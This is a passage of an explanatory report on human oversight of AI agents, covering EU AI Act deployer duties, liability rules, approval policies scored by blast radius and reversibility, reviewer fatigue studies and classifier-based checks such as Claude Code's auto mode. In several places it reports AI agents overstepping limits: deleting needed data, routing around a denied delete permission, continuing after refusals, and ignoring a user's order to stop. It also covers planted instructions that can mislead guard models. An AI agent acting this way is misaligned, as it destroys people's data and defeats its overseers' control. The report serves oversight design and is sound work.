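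An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, and a cap limits the amount. Without an indemnity, the company would have to prove that the vendor broke the contract or was negligent, perhaps using records that only the vendor holds. Even with one, the company may recover little, because software vendors commonly cap what they owe at about a year's fees and exclude indirect losses such as lost revenue. If losing the billing records costs the company €2 million and the cap is €60,000, the company recovers at most 3 per cent of its loss. It can try to buy a higher cap for lost data, though a small vendor's promise to pay €2 million is worth little unless an insurer backs it. The vendor also has a fair argument for a cap, because it had no say in the company's decision to let an engineer approve permanent deletions in 72 seconds.

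### The EU's AI Act and its new timetable

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these contract terms into legal duties. It distinguishes a provider, which develops a system and markets it under its own name, from a deployer, which uses the system in its work. Most of the relevant duties apply to high-risk systems, which include systems for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit assessment, and safety components of certain regulated products. An agent that tidies up ordinary storage is probably not high-risk, so the company in the example would have to rely on its contract.

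The provider must build the system so that people can oversee it. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14*, part of the European Commission's online edition of the law, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and to remain aware of automation bias. (Biometric identification has a two-person rule as well.)

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. If a serious incident occurs, they must tell the provider immediately, then the authorities. Naming a supervisor is not enough to prove compliance. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that,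 in practice, firms point to an organisational chart, which does not show what would make the reviewer intervene or what happens next.

Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes responsibility for automation bias as unevenly divided. The provider must enable overseers to be aware of the bias, while Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties, does not mention it. Yet the deployer sets the workload and time pressure that make the bias worse, and an on-screen warning does not give reviewers more time for each case.

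Deployers must keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". A bank that uses a scoring service on a vendor's servers may control none of the logs, so it could comply fully without holding any evidence.

Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes a provider, with all of a provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, as a bank would by using a general-purpose chatbot to assess borrowers. The original vendor must then cooperate, which under amendments that took effect in July 2026 includes providing technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. A vendor avoids this duty if it clearly specifies that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.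 Many vendors will probably put this in their standard terms, so buyers should check for it before they build anything.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with the firms that supply its models, tools and services, specifying what information and help those firms will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. A bank that only uses a finished scoring system is not a party to these agreements. It receives the provider's instructions for use, but needs its own contract for anything beyond what the Act guarantees it.

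None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for the regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The legislators delayed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Credit assessment is among the postponed uses, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. The same regulation makes vendors and suppliers liable to fines for breaching the cooperation duties in Article 25.

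Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, so a bank could still be using an exempt scoring system in 2029. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Contracts that companies sign now will govern most of these relationships for at least a year, and some for much longer.

### Who pays when somebody is harmed

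The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. An injured person must prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Pliauskaite (2024) explains in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* that the directive covers software, including AI systems and software used over the internet.

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Many summaries still use the earlier wording, "after 9 December", which the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed in May. Older products remain under the old rules unless a substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones, according to Product Law Perspective (2026). Vendors that update their models every few weeks may therefore soon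 bring their older products under the new rules.

The directive would do little for either the storage company or a refused borrower. It compensates people, not companies, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains, so the company cannot claim for its lost billing records. It covers injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss, so a borrower who loses only money cannot claim either. The directive would do far more for a patient injured by a faulty diagnostic system. A vendor cannot use a contract to escape liability to that patient, and a court can order it to disclose evidence. If the vendor refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The patient may therefore have better access to the vendor's records than a hospital that did not ask for them in its contract.

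The California Legislature took a narrower step with *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the *California Tech Legislation Roundup* by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) sets out the legislators' concern that learning systems can behave in ways neither developers nor users foresee, so courts may struggle to decide who is to blame.

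The law only partly addresses this concern. A defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that another party was more at fault. If the storage company's customers sued in California over wrong bills, the company and the vendor could not blame the agent, but they could blame each other. The vendor would have a better defence if it had warned the company about rarely used volumes under the clause on known failure modes. The company would then find it hard to call the deletion unforeseeable, so it needs to act on the warnings it asks for.

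### Guidance for banks and for AI agents

In June 2023 the three main US federal banking regulators (the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency) issued joint guidance on banks' use of third parties. It does not have the force of law, but examiners use such guidance when they inspect banks. Its central principle is that a bank remains responsible for the safe and legal conduct of any activity it outsources. The guidance covers the whole relationship, from choosing a vendor to ending the contract. It advises banks to consider contract terms on audit rights, the information a vendor must provide, its use of subcontractors, and indemnities. It also suggests checking whether a liability cap is in proportion to the loss the bank might suffer, which the €60,000 cap clearly would not be.

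Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority launched in January 2026, fits the storage company more closely because it deals specifically with agents. It advises organisations to assess and limit an agent's risks before using it, keep people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls and give users the information they need. Accountability includes dividing responsibilities with outside suppliers as well as among staff. The framework is voluntary, so a vendor that declines to follow it breaks no law, but a company outside Singapore could use it as a checklist in negotiations.

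### A refused loan

The difference between owing an explanation and being able to give one is clearest when several firms contribute to a decision. Suppose a woman in an EU country applies to her bank for a €12,000 loan. A data supplier sells records of people's unpaid bills to a scoring vendor, which uses them to calculate credit scores. The bank refuses applicants who score below 600, and she scores 570. A credit officer, who has two minutes for the case, confirms the refusal.

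Two things have gone wrong. The supplier attached to her file an unpaid phone bill that belongs to someone else with the same name. The vendor updated its model in September, giving recent unpaid bills more weight. She would have received the following scores with and without the bill, under the old and new models.

| | With the false phone bill | With the correct record |
|---|---|---|
| Model before September | 605, approved | 650, approved |
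| Model after September | 570, refused | 640, approved |

The refusal required both the false bill and the update. The supplier could truthfully say that the applicant would have got the loan in August with the same record, and the vendor could truthfully say that its new model would have approved her on accurate data. The bank also contributed by keeping the cut-off of 600 it had chosen for the old model. The credit officer approved the refusal, which looked like any other.

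Filling in that table requires both versions of the model, her file as it stood on the day, and the corrected record. The bank has only her application form and the number 570. Piernot observes that organisations often lack the evidence to explain the decisions they must account for, and here two other companies hold the missing evidence. If the vendor has overwritten the old model, nobody can fill in the top row.

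The bank still owes her an answer. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would require it to give the specific reasons for the refusal. In the EU, data protection law gives people rights to information about automated decisions, and the duty to provide it may extend to the vendor. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. She could therefore have a second company to ask, though the ruling doesn't ensure that either company has kept the right records.

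Once the AI Act's duties apply, the vendor will be the provider of the scoring system and the bank its deployer. The data supplier will probably owe information to the vendor under a written agreement, but the bank may have no contract with the supplier and may not know its name. Schnurr considers whether the firm that needs information along such a chain should contract with every supplier, or whether each firm should ask its direct supplier. He favours the second approach because a firm cannot contract with a supplier it cannot identify. He also recommends limiting the duty to provide information to suppliers that have a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. Otherwise, he argues, rules for sensitive uses would spread to ordinary digital services whose owners do not know that an AI system is using them.

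This is a sensible way to avoid hundreds of contracts, though it suits large suppliers. (CERRE, the think tank that published the paper, counts Apple and Microsoft among its members, and they supported or contributed to the project. Schnurr alone is responsible for the conclusions.) It also makes the applicant wait. If each contract allows 30 days for a reply, a question that goes from the bank to the vendor and then to the supplier could take two months to answer, and the weakest contract limits what the applicant can find out.

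The model version, the main reasons for the score and the records behind them can help the bank prevent a bad decision as well as explain one afterwards, so the bank would do better to receive them with the score. The credit officer could then have seen "unpaid phone bill" and asked the applicant about it before refusing the loan.

### Whether the law makes the reviewer a scapegoat

The credit officer's position raises an objection to requiring a person in the process at all. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) takes four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer must have a means of intervening, access to the information needed to judge the decision, real freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role, such as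 wanting the outcome to be fair. The paper offers practical advice and does not interpret the law.

The credit officer meets the first condition, since the screen has an override button, but fails the second. Whether the officer meets the third depends on the bank. The EDPS describes a system that Polish employment offices used from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the classification, but they had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

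Even the fourth condition depends partly on the employer. The EDPS cites experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. Participants were no more inclined to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. A bank that wants its officers to question refusals has to show them that it regards a wrong refusal as a loss to the bank.

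Critics say that a law requiring a human reviewer can make matters worse when these conditions are missing. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) argue that UK and EU law encourages unnecessary scapegoating by paying too little attention to how much the person can contribute. They distinguish three arrangements. In the weakest, the person can only stop the process, like a driver who accepts or ignores a suggested route. In the next, the person makes one real choice at the end, such as picking from several routes. In the strongest, the person and the system exchange information repeatedly, and the person's answers affect the result. An engineer who can only approve or refuse a deletion is in the weakest arrangement, but the change log would look much the same in the strongest.

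Chiodo and colleagues also argue that every arrangement involves a trade-off. The more a person shapes the result, the more reasonable it is to hold that person responsible, but the harder it becomes to predict or explain what the combined process does. Good records of each exchange could presumably make the process easier to explain, though no easier to predict. They also cite an older and more troubling criticism from Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy. Green reviewed government policies on human oversight and concluded that they generally leave flawed algorithms in place, make them look legitimate and shield vendors and agencies from accountability.

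The law can place the duties on organisations rather than on the reviewer. The EDPS says that providers and employers must create the four conditions, and that operators should not bear sole responsibility for meeting them. After a failure, it wants a root-cause analysis that covers why the system produced so many alerts or why the procedures gave so little guidance, not only why the operator missed something. In the AI Act, likewise, Article 14 binds the provider and Article 26 the deployer, and neither imposes a duty on the individual overseer.

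This answers the objection about legal liability fairly well, but not the one about blame. Neither article stops a bank from disciplining the credit officer, and "necessary support" is vague enough that a bank allowing two minutes per case might claim to have provided it. The law would protect reviewers better if it required evidence that they had enough time and information. Until it does, a bank can adopt the EDPS's advice as an internal rule and obtain the four scores from its vendor before it decides whether the officer did anything wrong.

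## Deciding which actions a person must approve

The credit officer with two minutes per case and the engineer with 72 seconds both get more decisions from their employers than anyone could examine. Suppose a proper review of one of the agent's changes takes 4 minutes, enough to open the inventory entry, compare it with the request and write down a reason. Reviewing all 400 of a day's changes would take 1,600 minutes, or nearly 27 hours. The company has three engineers who can each spare 2 hours a day, or 360 minutes in total.

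The organization could find eleven more engineers, which is expensive, or cut each review to 54 seconds, which would bring back the reflex approvals. Otherwise, it has to let most changes go ahead without a person's approval. The policy owner must then decide in advance which changes those are, because an engineer who decided case by case would already be reviewing them.

### Scoring blast radius and reversibility

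The policy owner starts by listing action types. Each type names an operation and what it acts on, such as "delete a storage volume in the live system", because "delete" alone covers both a scratch file and a customer database. Each type gets one score for blast radius and another for reversibility, and the two scores determine what approval, if any, it needs.

| | Affects one team's own systems | Affects systems that several teams share | Affects customers or the whole company |
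|---|---|---|---|
| Staff can undo it within an hour | Automatic checks | One approver | Two approvers |
| Staff can undo it, but slowly or at a high cost | One approver | Two approvers | Two approvers |
| Nobody can undo it | Two approvers | Two approvers | Forbidden to the agent |

The agent has no permission to start a forbidden action, but an engineer can still carry it out by hand after any necessary discussion. Setting the boundaries between the cells takes judgement, and a hospital would presumably set them more strictly than a shop.

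The deletion of the billing records needs two approvers if its blast radius is scored from the request alone, but the agent is forbidden to carry it out if the score is based on what the disk holds. A scoring rule can use only recorded information, so a volume with no recorded contents should get the worst score until someone finds out what is on it.

Amazon Web Services gives its customers similar advice. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* suggests that agents read data without approval, that one reviewer approve minor changes, and that deletions, payments and messages to outsiders face a stricter check, possibly by several people. It recommends using fixed rules to sort actions into these levels. A language model that reads the same documents as the agent could be misled by the same hidden instruction, such as a line in a file describing a dangerous command as routine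 maintenance. A rule that depends only on the operation and its target is much harder to fool in this way.

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a gate that applies prohibitions first, then permissions, and sends any remaining action to a person. The order matters because, if permissions came first, a rule that lets the agent delete temporary volumes could allow a deletion that a prohibition would have stopped. The last step also covers action types that nobody thought of. Huang and Zhou warn that a coarse classification blocks safe actions, while a very fine one is a burden to maintain.

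Approvers will want to give some types of action standing approval. AWS accepts this for routine operations if each approval covers a specific command or resource and staff can audit and revoke it. A standing approval for all deletions, however, would mean that no person reviews any deletion. If nobody answers a request in time, AWS recommends passing it to another reviewer or using a safe default, which usually means blocking the action.

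### Why the agent and the difficulty of the task are poor guides

At the company, one agent proposes everything from trivial settings changes to permanent deletions, so trust in the agent cannot determine which of its actions need a person's approval. Some managers would rather set approval rules by agent and give trusted agents more freedom.

The difficulty of a task is also a poor guide to whether a person should approve it. An agent can delete a volume with one short command, whereas it can spend hours on difficult programming in a folder where it can do no harm. People seem to supervise easy work more closely. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 actions by agents that other organisations had built on the company's Claude models. It estimated that a person was involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code,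 but only 67 per cent on complex ones, partly, perhaps, because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

In the same study, Claude classed only 0.8 per cent of actions as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If this is roughly right, most organisations have few enough irreversible actions to give them a lot of attention. (At the invented company they make up 2 per cent.) The figure is an estimate, and Claude could not always tell a real action from a simulated one. It also covers only single actions, so it would miss fifty small settings changes that together lock everybody out of a system.

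Context can change the risk of an action even when the command stays the same. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the company's internal log in which a user asked Claude Code, its programming agent, to cancel "my job", meaning a task running on shared computers. The agent picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it, though it could have been a colleague's. Cancelling one's own job is trivial, but the command looks the same as the one for cancelling someone else's. The policy owner can therefore let circumstances raise an action's risk score. AWS mentions the time of day, where the request came from and how often similar requests arrive, so the agent's tenth deletion in an hour might need a person's approval even if the first nine did not.

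Software practitioners already weigh permissions in much this way. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, about 77 per cent said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 67 per cent were less willing to grant a request that did not fit the task. About 82 per cent were more willing when the agent worked in an isolated environment. One interviewee who was wary of deletions relied on backups to recover from mistakes. Salerno and colleagues conclude that permission requests should state whether an action can be rolled back, and that irreversible actions should require stronger warnings or extra confirmation.

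People who judge single requests well do not necessarily write good rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. A second group saw only the actions that an AI model had not cleared. A third group set rules in advance for four categories (spending, sending, deleting and reading private information), choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

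The group that set its own rules did worst, stopping about 40 per cent of the unrequested actions, compared with 60 per cent for people who decided everything case by case and 54 per cent for the group with the model. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they mostly said yes. Every private-data action that day was unrequested, so "never" would not have blocked anything they wanted, but 23 of the 35 participants, who could not have known this in advance, chose "ask" there too. A policy owner with a few months of past proposals can do better, and should have to justify choosing "ask a person", because it places a burden on people and, though it feels cautious, leaves the decision to be made later.

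### Fitting the reviews into the day

With the table applied, the company's day looks like this.

| Changes | Number | Route | Minutes of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confined and easily undone | 320 | Automatic checks | 0 |
| Shared, but undone within an hour | 72 | One approver, 4 minutes | 288 |
| Permanent | 8 | Two approvers, 4 minutes each | 64 |
| Total | 400 | | 352 |

The plan barely fits within 360 minutes. If one engineer is ill, the other two have 240 minutes. After reviewing the permanent changes, they can review 44 of the 72 shared changes, and the other 28 should wait until the next day. A manager who tells them to review the whole queue anyway has changed the policy without saying so.

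Four minutes is also rather short for reviewing a permanent deletion. If each approver took 15 minutes for each of the 8 permanent changes, those reviews would use 240 minutes and leave time for only 30 of the shared changes. The policy owner would have to find 42 shared changes that could safely run under automatic checks. This is probably worthwhile, because a mistake among the 42 would cause up to an hour of disruption and repair, whereas a mistake among the 8 may destroy the billing records. Making some of the 8 reversible, for instance by keeping deleted data for a few days, would be better still, since they would then need less review.

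### How quickly attention runs out

The calculation assumes that a person who has 4 minutes will use them. In Yan's experiment, participants who decided on all 18 actions spent about 142 seconds in total, or about 8 seconds per action, although nobody hurried them.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the most striking figures on fatigue. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether each of the agent's actions may go ahead, instead of the user. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the figures to explain the new default, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The post reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents. The approval rate proves little by itself, since most prompts are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve most of them too. The rejection rate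 is more telling, though users may often be asking for a better plan rather than stopping a dangerous one. A plan to delete forty idle volumes gives the user a reason to ask how the agent knows they are idle, which a prompt to run one command does not.

Anthropic also ran an experiment in a specially built test environment with 1,053 paid testers, recruited by an outside research firm. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but not that it was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran whatever the tester chose. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6 per cent), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

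The testers had no project or customers to lose, so engineers looking after their own systems would probably do better. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers, in which case fatigue does not explain the whole decline. Even so, 17 per cent is a poor result for people who had just started. Human review also added almost nothing to the classifier, because people stopped only 6 commands that it let through, while 110 got past both.

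Participants in Yan's study did much better, stopping 60 per cent of the unrequested actions when they were shown all 18 actions. The tasks differed, but one likely reason is that 7 of Yan's actions were unrequested, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one bad command in a long series of ordinary ones. Yan also described each action in plain language. A real company's approval queue is more like Anthropic's test, unless the policy owner removes routine changes from it. Even that may not be enough. In Yan's second group, the AI model cleared 8 ordinary actions and sent all 7 unrequested ones to the participants, who still approved 46 per cent of the unrequested actions.

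In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48 per cent of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 21 per cent said they approved them by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. Respondents probably overstated how careful they were. One interviewee described reading nothing when a deadline was three hours away. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. Software that learned its rules from users who approve 97 per cent of prompts would approve nearly everything.

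People who tire of prompts also switch them off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and that nearly half of command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Most of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything. A company that asks people to approve too many actions may get less review than if it had asked them to approve fewer.

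Turan (2026) models this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. A guard scores each action an agent proposes, lets low-scoring actions through and sends the rest to a person. The person is perfectly reliable up to a set number of reviews, after which reliability falls by 2 percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20 per cent. The safest policy is between the extremes, because the guard misses dangerous actions if it sends too few to the person, and a tired reviewer misses them if it sends too many. In a test on 125 deliberately difficult actions, with a reviewer who was perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews, the best policy sent 64 per cent of actions to the person and let through 42 per cent of the dangerous ones, compared with 57 per cent when every action was sent.

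By the same formula, one engineer at the company who reviewed all 400 changes would catch a bad deletion at a random place in the queue about 29 per cent of the time. Three engineers sharing the plan's 88 reviews would have about 29 each and would hardly tire. This comparison is encouraging, but Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people. In the model, a fresh reviewer also never makes a mistake, whereas Anthropic's testers were far from infallible. The model is therefore better evidence for sending reviewers fewer changes than for any particular number.

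Turan also tested whether reviewers would agree on which actions are risky, using a language model to play a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer. Agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Because the reviewers were simulated, the result is weak evidence of how far real engineers would agree. If a company's approvers differ nearly as much, whether a proposal is approved will depend on who is on duty. The policy owner can prevent some of this by deciding how much risk the company accepts and writing it into the table.

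### What automatic checks catch

Under automatic checks, software examines a change before it runs and either allows or blocks it. Claude Code's auto mode, the best documented example, works in stages, according to the *How we built* post. It allows a fixed list of actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file. It also allows edits to files inside the user's project, because the user can review them later. Everything else goes to a classifier, a second AI model that receives the user's requests and the commands the agent wants to run. The classifier does not receive the agent's explanations, which might bias its decision, or the web pages and files the agent has read, where an attacker might have planted instructions. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision returns to a person.

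The classifier starts with a quick yes-or-no filter, then reasons carefully about whatever the filter stopped. In Anthropic's tests, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. The second step cut this to 0.4 per cent, but the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6 to 17 per cent on a small set of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. At the company, the filter alone would wrongly stop about 27 of the 320 confined changes a day, and reviewing those would take 108 minutes that the engineers do not have. With the second step, it would wrongly stop only one or two. A few more misses are acceptable for changes that staff can easily undo.

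The company's spring tests implied about 10 bad permanent changes a year. At the same 17 per cent miss rate, the automatic check would let through one or two of them. People who caught only 13.6 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did, would let through eight or nine. These rates come from different tests, and rates in practice would differ, but the automatic check is probably worth running on permanent changes too, before the two approvers see them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

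More recent tests suggest that the checks are improving. The UK firm Apollo Research tested auto mode against invented dangerous actions. The classifier missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so some of the gap may come from differences in the work. Auto mode has spread quickly. By 12 November 2026, interactive sessions started in it on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

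A classifier of this kind might well have missed the danger to the billing volume, because someone had told the agent to find and delete idle volumes and the command did that. Like the engineer, the classifier would have needed an accurate inventory entry to detect the danger.

### Amazon's case against approval, and the case for keeping people involved

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, thinks companies should stop relying on human approval, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. He compares approvers to a nurse in an emergency room, who responds to every alarm on the first day but less diligently after weeks of false ones. Nothing terrible happens, and the weaker response becomes normal until a real emergency arrives. Brandwine expects people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions to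 decline similarly, from doing a good job to an okay one and then quickly to a poor one.

Amazon's alternative starts with permissions. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, every agent has a maximum level of access, and further limits depend on the task. Each agent also has its own identity, so the log shows that an agent acted on behalf of Eric, not that Eric acted. Whoever deployed the agent remains responsible for what it does, even if nobody approved that step. Brandwine concedes that none of this is foolproof. An agent told to upgrade a database may try to delete and recreate it, and if it lacks permission to delete, it looks for another way to achieve the same result. Brandwine says that explaining to the agent why the action is prohibited works much better.

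A practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had a similar experience. After several refusals, the agent stopped asking and carried on, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the limits. A prohibition should therefore cover the outcome as well as the command. For example, a company that wants to protect customer data should prohibit the agent from destroying it by any route, not just from running the delete command, even though the broader rule is harder to enforce.

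Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue for keeping people involved. Instructions to agents are vague, and only the user knows some of the information an agent needs. A more capable model would still lack that information. Using one language model to guard another is also circular, since an attacker who can mislead the agent may be able to mislead the guard. They cite the history of browser security warnings in response to the objection that human review cannot scale. Most people used to click straight through these warnings, and researchers made them simpler and rarer instead of abolishing them.

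Wang and colleagues also found that 15 of the 21 commercial agent systems they examined asked for approval while the agent worked, and that none relied on a model to judge whether actions matched the user's intent. They took this as evidence that industry had learned to trust people more. Their survey ended in April 2026, and Claude Code adopted such a classifier as its default in August, which weakens this part of their argument but not their point about missing information.

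The two positions are closer than they seem. Wang and colleagues want low-risk actions to go ahead without approval, and Brandwine's fixed prohibitions leave destructive work to people. They would differ mainly over the company's 72 shared changes. Brandwine's approach seems stronger for these, provided that the permissions are narrow, because mistakes can be repaired and there are enough changes to tire the people approving them. For the 8 permanent changes, a person has to find out whether anybody still needs the data, because permission settings can't determine that.

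A person can also supervise an agent by watching and interrupting it instead of approving each action. Anthropic found that newer Claude Code users let everything run without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to more than 40 per cent among users with 750 sessions. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic argues from this that regulators should not require a person to approve every action. That is reasonable for a long programming task with many chances to step in, but interrupting does not help with a deletion that takes a second. Yan recounts how an AI safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Because an agent can ignore an instruction in a prompt, the policy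 owner needs a permission that it cannot ignore.

### Who answers when an automatic check misses

Suppose the policy owner scored deleting storage volumes as easy to undo because the deletion software kept the data for seven days. An administrator has since turned that setting off to save money. The deletion of the billing records now runs under automatic checks, the classifier passes it, and this time the change log doesn't name an engineer.

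In a conference talk summarised in AWS's *Implementing Human-in-the-Loop controls for multi-agent AI systems*, Mahapatro said that autonomous agents do not absorb responsibility when things go wrong in live systems. A classifier's miss rate does not show who is responsible for a loss. The policy owner chose the route, the administrator made the score wrong, somebody deployed the agent, and the vendor built a check that failed. Each can blame the others, much as the data owner and model owner could before.

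Amazon's rule that the deployer is responsible for an agent's actions at least identifies someone who is accountable. It is fairer than blaming an approver, because a deployer can limit the agent's permissions beforehand. But the deployer may not know about the administrator's change, and a log that traces every action to one person also makes that person easy to blame. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud business, has accused Amazon of putting more effort into defending its AI's reputation than into defending its engineers. The Next Web reports that IBM has called putting a human in the loop "liability laundering" and wants people accountable at every stage of development instead.

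The company can avoid some of this by deciding who takes over the approver's duties whenever it moves an action type to automatic checks. The policy owner should be responsible for the chosen route and for rescoring the action type when somebody changes how the action works. The model owner should be responsible for knowing how often the check fails on the company's own changes, for example by planting known bad ones. The executor should have to report a change like the administrator's before it takes effect. The accountable senior manager is still responsible for the whole loss and should sign the list of action types that run without a person's approval. The vendor will probably pay little, because Anthropic says that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and a customer that used it alone for permanent deletions would have ignored the advice to review them.

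The classifier's mistakes could also put the blame on the wrong person. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier might treat this as consent to overwrite the project's history. If a company's records show only that the user authorised the action, an investigator may blame someone who never knew what the agent was about to do. The log should quote the words the classifier treated as consent, so the investigator can see what the user actually agreed to.

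## Showing the approver what an action will do

The company's engineers now review 80 changes a day instead of 400, and have about 4 minutes for each. How well they use that time depends partly on what the screen shows them. Suppose that on 3 December the request to delete the storage volume looks like this.

| Field | First screen |
|---|---|
| Request | Delete idle volume vol-0417 |
| Reason | No activity for 63 days |
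| Benefit | Saves €40 a month |
| Agent's check | No dependencies found |
| Choices | Approve, refuse |

This screen makes it easy to approve the action without thinking, because it lists a benefit but no possible loss and gives the engineer nothing to examine in the 4 minutes. Yet every line could be accurate. The billing software last used the volume on 1 October, and the agent may well have looked for dependencies in an inventory that does not link the volume to billing.

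### What a disclosure contains

A blast-radius disclosure shows the approver, before they approve an action, what it will affect and which effects can't be undone. It needs five items, most of which come from different sources.

| Item | For the storage volume | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | Which volume, in which system, and whether erasure is immediate | The command that the deletion software will run |
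| Reach | The programs that use the volume, and whatever relies on those programs | Dry runs, dependency maps and records of where the data came from |
| Scale | How many customers and how much money | Customer and financial records |
| Permanence | Whether another copy exists, and how long the software keeps deleted data | The backup catalogue and the deletion settings |
| Unknowns | Anything above that the records do not settle | Gaps in the other sources |

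The exact action needs checking even when it seems obvious. In April 2022 the software company Atlassian set out to remove an old app from its customers' sites and instead deleted 883 entire sites. Atlassian (2022) reports that the team requesting the deletion had supplied the identification numbers of the sites instead of the app. The deletion software accepted both kinds of number and gave no warning about whether it would delete an app or a site. Colleagues who reviewed the script checked which function it called and how, but not what the numbers referred to. A trial in a test system could not reveal the mistake because the numbers did not exist there. A first run on 30 real sites went well because the numbers for those sites dated from before the mix-up.

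The second run took 23 minutes, and some customers waited up to 14 days to get their sites back. No AI agent was involved. The reviewers were looking at a list of numbers, and they would probably have stopped if the screen had described it as "883 entire customer sites".

### Why the agent's own description is not enough

Tests of recent agents suggest that approvers should not rely on what the agent writes for the five items, even though it could write all of them easily and fluently.

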